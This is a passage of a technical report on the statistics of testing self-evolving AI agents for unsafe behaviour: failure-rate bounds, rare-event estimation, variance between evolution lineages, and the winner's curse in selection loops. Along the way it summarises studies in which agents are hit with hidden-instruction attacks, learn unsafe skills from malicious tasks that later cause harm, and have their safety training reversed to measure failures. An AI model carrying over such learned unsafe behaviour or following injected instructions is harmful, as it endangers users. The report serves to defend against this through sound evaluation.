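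|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.10% | 299 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.16% | 473 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.21% | 628 | 6,290 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of rollouts in advance. If they plan 299 rollouts but extend the test to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% will pass about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by reinforcement learning, suggests adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. Stopping early and failing the agent can't produce a false pass, but giving it repeated chances to pass requires a stricter bound.

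### What a Bayesian prior adds

A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the evaluator's beliefs about p before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the 95% bound after n clean rollouts is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). For 150 rollouts this is 1.96%, compared with 1.98% for the exact bound. Unlike the exact bound, the Bayesian bound means that p has a 95% probability of being below 1.96%, given the prior.

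A more optimistic prior, with a density proportional to (1 − p)^1000, has the same effect as 1,000 extra clean rollouts and lowers the bound after 150 real ones to 0.26%. Anyone who uses it should be able to explain what evidence justifies those extra rollouts. An even stronger prior gives a 50% chance that the agent can never fail and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After only 18 clean rollouts, the probability that the agent can never fail reaches 95%, so the 95% bound is zero. Yet an agent that fails in 5% of rollouts would have a 40% chance of passing all 18.

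Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reduce this dependence on a single prior. They calculate the worst-case probability, over a collection of priors, that the software will run without failure.

### Twenty clean rounds of 150 rollouts

Suppose a loop the size of Safety Harness Evolution runs 150 attacked rollouts of the incumbent per round and produces no unsafe outcome in 20 rounds. Together, these 3,000 clean rollouts would support the claim that the final agent's unsafe rate is below 0.1% only if the agent were the same in every round, the rollouts were independent, and the tasks were like those the agent will meet in deployment.

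Evolution breaks the first requirement. Suppose the first 19 versions never fail and the last one fails 1% of the time. All 150 of its rollouts will be clean 22% of the time, and the record will then show 3,000 clean rollouts and a claimed bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the final version's true failure rate. Only rollouts of the final version count towards its bound, and 150 clean ones give a bound of 2%. If a version stays in use for several rounds, its rollouts can be pooled. The final harness in the study by Qu and colleagues was the incumbent for two rounds, or 300 attacked rollouts, which would have given a bound of 1% if all had been clean.

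*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that after a model update, evaluators can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs if the tested system has changed materially.

An old version's record can still count if there is good evidence that the new version is no worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a Bayesian method for using such evidence when one system replaces another. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring D, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome. If the types include "unsafe", the new version's unsafe rate can't exceed the old one's by more than D. But showing that D is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 comparisons with no differences, which requires as many rollouts of the new version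 as testing it from scratch. The evidence therefore has to come from something other than rollouts, such as a review showing that an edit can't affect the failure in question.

Pooled rounds do support a claim about the average. If the versions' unsafe rates are p₁ to p₂₀, the chance that every rollout is clean is

Π (1 − pᵣ)^150 ≤ (1 − p̄)^3000,

where the product runs over the 20 rounds and p̄ is the average of the rates. With independent rollouts, 3,000 clean ones therefore bound the average rate at 0.1%. This holds even though each version depends on earlier results, provided that its rollouts take place after it is fixed. The average describes the risk to people who used the agent throughout its evolution. It is also compatible with one version at 2% and 19 that never fail, which is why it adds nothing to the bound for the final version.

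### Failures on tasks that nobody tested

The 3,000 rollouts in this example aren't independent samples of similar tasks either, because they are 200 rollouts on each of 15 tasks. If the patchy agent from earlier always fails on a share f of tasks, a random sample of N tasks contains none of them with probability (1 − f)^N, however often the evaluator repeats each task. The rule of three therefore applies to the number of tasks. With 15 clean tasks, f could be as high as 18%, and with 185 it could be as high as 1.6%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 different tasks.

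Failures do cluster in this way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in arithmetic problems. For one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Small changes in wording can matter as much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful questions in 25 ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

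Repeated attempts do help to bound the risk on a tested task, but the bound tightens slowly. *REIN* (2026) calculates that seeing no events in 8 attempts at one prompt still allows a probability of up to 31%, and seeing none in 64 allows up to 4.6%. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully in a single attempt at temperature 0, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per request at temperature 1.

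Even when the test tasks resemble those in deployment, as the bound requires, thousands may be too few to include the rare cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred.

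### Harm that takes several steps

Some harms require an agent to complete a series of steps, such as setting up its own servers. Evaluators may test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state. What a clean result implies about the whole series depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails a step.

Suppose an agent has 100 attempts to complete four steps in sequence, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing all four steps is about one in a million. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is 1.8%.

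*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound for an agent that failed all ten test attempts at each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of completing all four steps in deployment is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only for up to 10 if they erase none. An agent that records its progress in memory is probably closer to the second case. The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures could break this assumption.

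### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes one way to estimate rare failures without waiting for enough of them to occur. Each query has some probability p of producing a harmful output, even if none appears in the test. The method converts these probabilities to scores, −log(−log p), and plots them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict p for the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

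Forecasts that used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the line continues beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on toxic prompts from real users, where the harmful behavior was starting a response with an offensive word. They found that the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven.

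The line describes only the agent version whose probabilities were used to fit it. An edit that makes common queries safer may leave rare ones as dangerous as before, so each new version requires measuring the probabilities again and refitting the line.

### Importance sampling

Evaluators can also sample from a deliberately less safe model and correct for the difference. Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful response with probability 1 in 100,000, and the altered model gives it with probability 1 in 10. Each time the response appears, the evaluator counts it as 1/10,000 of a failure. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 such responses, which add up to 0.01 failures, or a rate of 1 in 100,000.

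Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a vector to the real model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the model's weights to make the failure more common. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small, old model, 95% of repeated estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true rate for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The 128 samples don't include the computation needed for training.

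The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the real one. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related extrapolation method, gives an example. If the altered model calls people "numbskull" more often but never "buffoon", the estimate will miss the "buffoon" insults.

This happened in tests by Reichherzer and colleagues. On one coding task, the altered model's failures included none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote, and importance sampling gave an estimate that was only 1.3% of the true failure rate. Their own method, ALE, reverses the effect of safety training until failures are common, measures how quickly the failure rate changes along the way, and extrapolates back to the real model. With 1,024 labeled rollouts per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the worst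 was about one-eighth of the measured rate.

ALE estimates the failure rates of two versions from the same batch, so it could suit an agent whose weights evolve. It needs the token probabilities of both versions and assumes that reversing the training makes the failure more common. An agent that evolves only its prompts, memory or tools has no second set of weights, so ALE doesn't apply to it in its published form.

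### Adaptive sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model but pause its responses partway through. They copy the responses that seem most likely to become harmful, drop some of the others and adjust the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For one story prompt with a toxic continuation rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the average of 40 estimates was within 1% of the reference value. But each estimate used 14,336 samples, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was still larger than the rate. The method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling for that prompt. It requires access to the model's internal activations.

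Kim and colleagues instead find which features of a problem tend to cause failures, sample problems with those features more often, and correct for the oversampling. This took up to 156 times fewer model calls than uniform sampling for the same precision. It works well when failures share features that the evaluator can vary, as they did in the arithmetic problems tested. Because the method always samples some problems from the original distribution, an evaluator could reuse the sampling plan on a new version of the agent without biasing the estimate. The savings would shrink if the new version failed on different problems.

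Most of these experiments measured single responses, not long agent runs with tools. The importance-sampling methods also need token probabilities, which customers of a hosted model often can't get. Kim and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers, and so does Jones and colleagues' method if the evaluator estimates each query's risk by repeated sampling.

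## Repeating the whole evolution, not only the rollouts

A claim that an evolution procedure makes agents safer is about the average over lineages, so each lineage counts as one observation, however many rounds and rollouts it contains.

### Three lineages of a banking agent

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, let an agent for a simulated bank learn from harmless tasks, then attacked it with instructions hidden in the data it read. They ran the whole process three times, starting each lineage with new practice runs. SkillOpt, a method that writes and revises a document of skills for the agent, changed the attack success rate by −7.4, +7.3 and +10.4 percentage points in the three lineages. An evaluator who ran only one lineage would have reported that SkillOpt makes the agent safer or less safe, depending on which lineage it was.

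These changes have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Each comes from comparing about 135 attacked rollouts of the evolved agent with 135 of the original, and chance variation in those rollouts accounts for a standard deviation of at most about 6 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 7 points or more from real differences between lineages, although this estimate is rough because there are only three lineages.

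Attack success rose by 3.4 points on average. If all the rollouts were independent, the 95% interval for the rise would run from −3.5 to +10.3 points. If each of the three lineages is instead treated as one observation, the interval runs from about −20 to +27. It is wider partly because the multiplier on the standard error is 4.30 for three observations, instead of 1.96.

SkillOpt also made the agent read the attacker's text more often in all three lineages. This agreement is weak evidence, because a method with no effect on average would move three lineages in the same direction a quarter of the time. Li and Zhu don't claim statistical significance from three lineages.

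### Adding lineages to the variance formula

Suppose an evaluator runs L lineages and tests each final version on the same N tasks, with m rollouts per task. Let G be the between-lineage variance, which is the variance of the final versions' true unsafe rates. B and W are again the variances between and within tasks. The average measured rate then has variance

Var = G/L + B/N + W/(LNm).

More rollouts reduce only the last term, and only more lineages reduce the first. (The formula leaves out a smaller term, which arises because different lineages may be risky on different tasks.)

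In this example, the average unsafe rate is 6%, the intraclass correlation is 0.3, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across lineages. The evaluator has 100 tasks and 2,400 rollouts for testing the final versions. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Lineages | Rollouts per task in each lineage | Standard error, these 100 tasks | Standard error, similar tasks | 95% interval, these 100 tasks |
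|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3.0 | 3.3 | cannot be estimated |
| 3 | 8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | about ±7.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | about ±2.7 |

With one lineage, the evaluator can't calculate an interval for the procedure, because a single final version doesn't show how much final versions differ. Three lineages make an interval possible, but it is wider than the unsafe rate itself. With eight, the choice of tasks becomes the largest source of error for a claim about similar tasks, so adding tasks would help more than adding lineages.

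### Pseudoreplication

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one case as separate cases. Suppose two evolution procedures are equally safe on average. An evaluator runs each procedure once, tests each final version with 2,400 rollouts, and applies the usual test for independent rollouts. With the numbers above, the evaluator would find a significant difference about 75% of the time instead of 5%. More rollouts would make this worse, because they shrink the calculated error while the real difference between the two lineages remains.

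Counting rounds as cases leads to the same mistake. In Safety Harness Evolution, for example, 12 of the 20 rounds measured the same harness. Even when the harness changes, the new one contains most of the old one.

An evaluator can calculate an interval without these formulas by resampling. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced one such method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for comparing ways of training language models. It accounts for both randomness in training and the limited number of test examples. For evolving agents, the evaluator would repeatedly draw whole lineages and whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculate the average each time. A study of authorization, covered in the section on held-out splits, resamples whole starting blocks instead of generations.

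Resampling doesn't make up for having too few lineages, since three lineages allow only ten different resamples. *MetaShare* (2026) reports medians and bootstrap intervals from five complete evolutions of each configuration. It also compares variants of its method under the same five sets of random conditions, so lineages are paired across variants much as an evaluator can pair tasks.

### How much lineages differ

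The largest body of evidence is about capability. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,030 evolutions with seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, usually eight evolutions per combination. They tested each final version 8 or 16 times, which let them separate testing noise from real differences between final versions. The standard deviation of the real differences ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the combination.

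Differences between lineages also grow as evolution continues. All lineages start from the same agent, so the variance between them starts at zero. Zeng and colleagues retested every intermediate version from 16 evolutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. By the last round, the standard deviation between lineages had reached 2 to 5 points. They attribute this to a random walk in which each round's unreliable choice of what to keep moves the lineages further apart. A stricter rule for accepting changes may therefore alter the spread, as a later section discusses.

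Some procedures may vary much less. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) repeated its whole evolution three times. The share of coding tasks solved had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the three evolved teams of agents, compared with 1.8 points across repeated tests of a team that doesn't evolve. This suggests that evolution added little variation. But a standard deviation from three observations is very uncertain, and the 95% interval here runs from about 0.8 to 10 points.

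To find a true difference of Δ between two procedures with 80% power, an evaluator needs about

2 × 2.8² × (G + E)/Δ²

lineages of each, where E is the variance from measuring one final version. For a difference of 3.4 points, which is typical of published comparisons, Zeng and colleagues calculate that this takes 5 lineages per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. They also examined 171 published results and found that only 6 averaged over more than one evolution.

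None of these figures are unsafe rates, so they show only what sizes of G are plausible. If the attack success rate under Safety Harness Evolution varied between lineages with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would take at least eight lineages to show an average reduction of 3.1 points, even if every final harness were measured perfectly. It would take about ten after allowing for uncertainty about the standard deviation. The published result comes from one lineage, and evolving another of the same size can take 5,400 rollouts or more.

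### Frozen checkpoints and repeated paths in EvoPathBench

A study that repeats whole evolutions still has to separate differences between lineages from the randomness of running any one agent. EvoPathBench, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), does this, although its main purpose is to track how an agent's individual abilities change as the agent evolves. It has 1,800 streams, each an ordered series of five learning tasks in simulated trading. The agent may update its memory or skills after each task, while its language model stays fixed.

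The streams come in three kinds, with 600 of each:

- Accumulation streams give five tasks of the same type, to see whether the agent learns something that works on new tasks.
- Interference streams give two tasks of one type and three unrelated ones, to see whether the agent keeps what it learned first.
- Reversal streams change the underlying rule after three tasks, to see whether the agent revises what it learned.

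The benchmark freezes the agent's memory or skills at six checkpoints, one before the first of five tasks and one after each task. A copy of the agent then attempts held-out tasks, and these tests can't affect the evolution. Each score is labeled separately by evolution path, checkpoint, held-out task and execution repeat. This report calls a path a lineage and an execution repeat a replication. The score is the trading return minus penalties for breaking risk limits, so it isn't an unsafe rate.

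Many runs of one evolved agent can measure its performance on one task precisely and still give the wrong sign for the method's average effect. In an appendix on execution randomness, Lin and colleagues took one agent evolved with SkillBoost, froze it after its fifth update, and ran it 50 times on each of two held-out tasks. On a task similar to those it had learned from, it beat the agent without evolution in 43 of 50 runs. On a task with a larger change in conditions, it did worse in 48 of 50 runs, by an average of 1.86 points (standard error 0.07). Yet across the whole benchmark, SkillBoost improved scores on tasks with changed conditions by 0.54 points.

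Another appendix reports an experiment in which three methods received the same five learning tasks in three different orders. The table gives the change in score relative to no evolution.

| Method | Original order | Reversed order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| SkillOpt | +5.6 | −3.9 | +0.9 |
| SkillBoost | −0.2 | +5.9 | +0.6 |

Each method came first under one of the orders. Lin and colleagues used the same random seeds, but hosted models can vary even with a fixed seed, so without repeats of each order, some of these differences could be chance. Still, an evaluator who repeats an evolution ten times with the tasks in the same order will miss any variation that comes from order. If a deployed agent will meet tasks in an unpredictable order, the evaluator should vary the order across the repeated lineages.

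### When a few lineages go badly wrong

An average over lineages can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose all ten lineages of one procedure end with an unsafe rate of 6%. Another procedure would have the same average if nine of its lineages ended at 2% and one at 42%.

The two procedures differ in the mean unsafe rate of their worst 10% of lineages, which is 6% for the first and 42% for the second. For the worst 20%, the means are 6% and 22%. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk.

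Lin and colleagues use it for losses of earlier learning. In the interference streams, they compare the score after the second task with the score after the fifth, and count any drop as a loss and any other result as zero. The table shows the losses for two of the methods and for an agent that does not evolve.

| Method | Share with a loss | Mean loss | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 23.6% | 0.93 | 7.46 |
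| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 1.45 | 12.67 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 0.72 | 5.80 |

SkillOpt's agents got worse slightly less often than the agent without evolution, but their worst losses were much larger. The worst tenth accounts for about 87% of SkillOpt's total loss. Lin and colleagues conclude that forgetting is concentrated in a minority of paths.

However, the worst tenth also accounts for about 81% of the loss for the agent without evolution. That agent stores nothing between tasks, so it has nothing to forget and its losses come from chance in running it. Concentrated losses alone therefore don't show that a few lineages went wrong. Lin and colleagues also report how each method differs from the agent without evolution, which is better evidence. SkillOpt's worst-case loss was 5.2 points larger than that agent's, and every other method's was smaller.

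In any such study, the worst lineages look worse than they are, partly because some of them had unlucky rollouts. An evaluator can correct this by using one set of rollouts to identify the worst lineages and a fresh set to measure them.

Finding bad lineages also requires running many of them. If one lineage in ten goes badly wrong, a sample of three will include no bad lineage 73% of the time, and a sample of eight will include none 43% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 29 lineages. With eight lineages, the "worst 10%" is less than one lineage, so the evaluator can only report the worst one.

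According to the benchmark's safety appendix, the tail matters because an agent can keep one mistaken instruction and apply it to many later decisions, so average performance can improve while a few lineages deteriorate badly. Lin and colleagues recommend monitoring the worst losses and storing old versions so that developers can undo an update. Stricter checks on updates halved the share of harmful updates the agent kept, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but also made it miss improvements in 16.5% of cases. The benchmark includes no deliberate attacks, so the tail could differ for an agent under attack.

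### What counts as one case in *Practice Makes Unsafe*

*Practice Makes Unsafe* includes malicious tasks, and its design produces many short lineages. It has 525 tasks in 25 episodes. In each episode, an agent starts with an empty skill library, alternates between blocks of malicious and related harmless tasks, and updates the library after each block. It then attempts three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the library carried over. The study tested 21 combinations of agent and evolution method. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

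Within one combination, the three final tasks in each episode share a library, so at most the episodes are independent of one another. The method EvoSkill on the agent OpenClaw did harm on 28% of the 75 final tasks. The standard error of that rate would be 5.2 points if all 75 tasks were independent, and 9.0 points if the three tasks in an episode always had the same outcome. The actual standard error lies between these values, and resampling whole episodes would estimate it.

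Small rates reflect very few events. A rate of 1.33% is one harmful task out of 75. The method SkillClaw had this rate on OpenClaw, but so did OpenClaw without any evolution.

Even the episodes are not fully independent, since the study built all 25 from three kinds of vulnerability. They give good evidence about those three and much less about how often other kinds would carry over. The 21 combinations are even less independent, because they share the same episodes, all use the model MiniMax-M2.7, and apply the same few methods to four agents. "15 of 21" therefore describes these combinations, and an evaluator shouldn't put an interval around it as if they were 21 randomly drawn agents.

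The comparison between malicious and harmless experience is stronger because only the tasks differ. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones.

The published rates are consistent with one evolution per episode and combination. This is an efficient way to estimate an average, for the same reason that new tasks are better than repeated rollouts: each new episode brings both a new lineage and new circumstances. But with only one evolution, no one can tell whether an episode ended in harm because its tasks were dangerous or because that particular evolution went badly. Repeating a few episodes from the start would separate the two.

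### Lineages of different lengths

Lineages can also differ in how long they last. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, test the results and decide when to stop. Each model had nine runs, three under each of three instructions, usually with a limit of 20 rewrites.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average number of rewrites |
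|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 |

The difference between the Claude models and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences could be, and even a model that stopped in all nine runs could have a true probability of stopping as low as 72%.

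Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rewrites, and the model still didn't stop. That run supplied 101 of the model's 243 rewritten prompts, so an average over all prompts would largely reflect that one run. In several of his analyses, Stroganov therefore averages within each run and then across runs, to give every run the same weight. The extra rewrites also added little new information. For 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites, a judge blindly compared answers from before and after the rewrite, and could not reliably prefer either version in any of the 20 cases.

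Evaluators of evolving agents face the same choice when some lineages stop early and others reach the round limit. They should decide in advance which version counts as final and include every lineage they started. Reporting only the lineages that stopped on their own would be like reporting only the rollouts that finished. The study can't show whether self-modification affects safety, because it examined the values stated in the prompts and did not test for unsafe behavior.

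### Does someone deploying one agent need other lineages?

A developer about to release one evolved agent could object that its users will deal with that agent, not with the average of all the agents that might have evolved instead. This is correct if the agent no longer changes. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that only testing noise limits what an evaluator can learn about a single fixed version. For example, the frozen SkillBoost agent did worse in 48 of 50 runs. Anyone planning to use it on similar tasks needs to know about those runs, and the method's better average would mislead them.

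The objection fails if the agent keeps evolving after release. Each update takes it further from the version the developer tested, and the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that the range of outcomes widens with every round. If a thousand customers each have a copy that learns from its own work, the provider is running a thousand lineages. The average over lineages then describes the provider's overall risk, and the worst 10% of lineages are the copies used by a hundred of those customers.

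A developer who expects to repeat the evolution, for example when a new language model replaces the old one, also needs to know how much the results vary, as does anyone choosing between two procedures before running either. A developer assessing a single frozen agent does not need other lineages, but may still evolve several agents to release the safest. The scores used to choose that agent will tend to make it look safer than it is.

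## How keeping the best-scoring version inflates its measured safety

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent and doesn't know that they all have the same true unsafe rate, 8.6%. The developer makes 150 independent rollouts of each, so every measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Some versions measure 7% and others 10%, and the developer keeps the one with the lowest measured rate. On average, that rate will be about 4.3%, half the true rate. Each measurement was about as likely to be too high as too low, but picking the lowest favors versions whose measured rates were too low by chance.

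### The size of the effect

When all versions are equally safe, picking the lowest measured rate means picking the most favorable error. The inflation is therefore the expected value of the largest of K errors. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that all K are below x standard errors is Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one is. The average of the largest is then

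κ_K = ∫ x · K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K − 1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general form of this integral, which a computer can evaluate. For K = 20 it is 1.87, and 1.87 × 2.3 = 4.3 points. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of unsafe rollouts gives 4.0, because low rates don't quite follow a normal distribution.)

| Versions compared | κ | Inflation, standard error 2.3 points | Inflation, standard error 1.15 points |
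|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Choosing the best of 100 versions instead of 20 adds only 1.5 points to the inflation. Running four times as many rollouts of each version halves the standard error, which halves the inflation.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a 1969 sale of drilling leases in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. When people bid for a jar worth $8.00 in classroom auctions, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auctions, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. Smith and Winkler (2006),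 in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem for anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value.

The assumption of independent errors often fails for agents, because the candidates are edits of the same original and tend to be lucky on the same tasks. Luck that all versions share doesn't help any of them win, so correlated errors reduce the inflation. At an error correlation of 0.5, the inflation from choosing the best of 20 is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which lowers it from 4.3 points to 3.0. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studies this case for candidate prompts.

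### Luck, and edits written for the test

The winner's curse can occur even if the model that edits the agent knows nothing about the selection tasks. Overfitting by the editor is a different problem. For example, an editor that has seen the agent try to install a note-taking app could add the rule "never install note-taking apps", which would fix that task but wouldn't stop the agent from installing a calendar app.

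New rollouts on the same tasks remove the inflation from lucky rollouts, but the rule about note-taking apps would pass again, and so would a version that happens to suit those tasks better than others. An evaluator can hide the selection tasks from the editor to test whether it adds to the inflation. Any inflation that remains must come from selection.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used a design of this kind for an agent that writes reports with citations. They improved its prompts with GEPA, a method in which a language model reads records of the agent's runs and rewrites the prompts. They used 24 tasks for training, another 24 to select the winning prompts, and 500 more to test them. No topic appeared in more than one set. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the cited sources supported the report. The winning prompts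 raised it by 0.202 on the selection tasks but by only 0.079 on the 500 held-out tasks.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from choosing a winner on few tasks with a noisy judge. Memorization seems an unlikely cause. Nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of answers to training questions, but the prompts gained only 0.090 even on the 24 training questions. The selection tasks covered other topics, so the memorized answers could hardly have helped there.

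The change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 from task to task, so its average over 24 tasks had a standard error of about 0.065. If the six new candidates GEPA tested had been equally good, with independent errors, a rough calculation suggests the best would have looked about 0.08 better than it was. The actual gap of 0.123 is within the normal range around that value. In two further runs of the whole procedure, the gaps were 0.160 and 0.034.

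The judge may not be the main source of the noise, however. When Lumer and colleagues averaged three judgments of each result in a smaller experiment, the gap was 0.049, compared with 0.043 for single judgments. Each figure comes from only two runs, but they suggest that much of the noise came from the choice of tasks and the agent's randomness.

### A formula for the overstatement

Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually partly better and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a loop that creates K candidates per round, scores them on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent. They write the measured gain of candidate k as

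Δ̂ₖ = Δₖ + c + ηₖ.

- Δₖ is the candidate's true gain over the incumbent. It varies between candidates with a standard deviation of s.
- c is an error that all candidates in the round share, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent's score is 3 points too high, every candidate's gain looks 3 points too small.
- ηₖ is the candidate's own luck, with a standard deviation of e.

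With normally distributed gains and errors, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain on average by

e²/√(s² + e²) × κ_K + E[c],

where κ_K is the factor from the table above and E[c] is the average of the shared error. On a fresh selection set, E[c] is zero. If the candidates are also equally good, s is zero and the formula reduces to e × κ_K, as in the opening example. The next table uses e = 2.3 points and a fresh selection set.

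| True spread between candidates (s) | Overstatement, best of 4 | Overstatement, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 2.3 points | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 4.6 points | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The overstatement shrinks as the true differences between versions grow, because the best-scoring version is then more likely to be the safest. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected an error in their original simulations.

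This formula applies to the best-scoring candidate before the loop decides whether to keep it. Keeping only candidates that appear to beat the incumbent adds more bias, even with just one candidate per round. Suppose a single candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the measured difference. It will look better 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

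### Inflation with 16, 64 and 256 items

Hu and Tang then measured the inflation in a pre-registered study. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. Hu and Tang used the same selection items in every round and measured true accuracy on 600 other items. The models saw examples of their failures from a separate pool, so they couldn't write instructions to fit particular selection items.

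The tasks were classifying questions by type, classifying messages from bank customers, and solving school mathematics problems. Each row of the table shows averages, in percentage points, over eight runs per selection-set size. The true gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on held-out items.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
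|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B, bank messages | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 7B, question types | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four rows and narrowly missed significance for bank messages (p = 0.058). For bank messages, the score on 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set reduced inflation in every row, but it produced clearly better instructions only for question types.

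Once Hu and Tang allowed for the effect of acceptance, the formula predicted the average overstatement well for changes accepted in the first round. The observed overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items (9.0 predicted) and 3.2 points with 64 items (3.8 predicted). Predictions for individual rows, each based on only a few accepted changes, were off by up to about 6 points.

Newer models and more elaborate methods had the same problem. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an already competent instruction, the reported gains from loops with 16 items were 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With GEPA, which started from its own strong prompts, the reported gain with 16 items was 25 points on both tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that when a search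 reuses benchmark items, the winner's score may not predict its performance on fresh data.

### Most later proposals did harm

Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on the held-out items in a separate set of runs. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of candidates were better than their incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average loss ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions made little difference. The first rewrite was often an improvement, especially for question types, but it replaced a one-sentence instruction.

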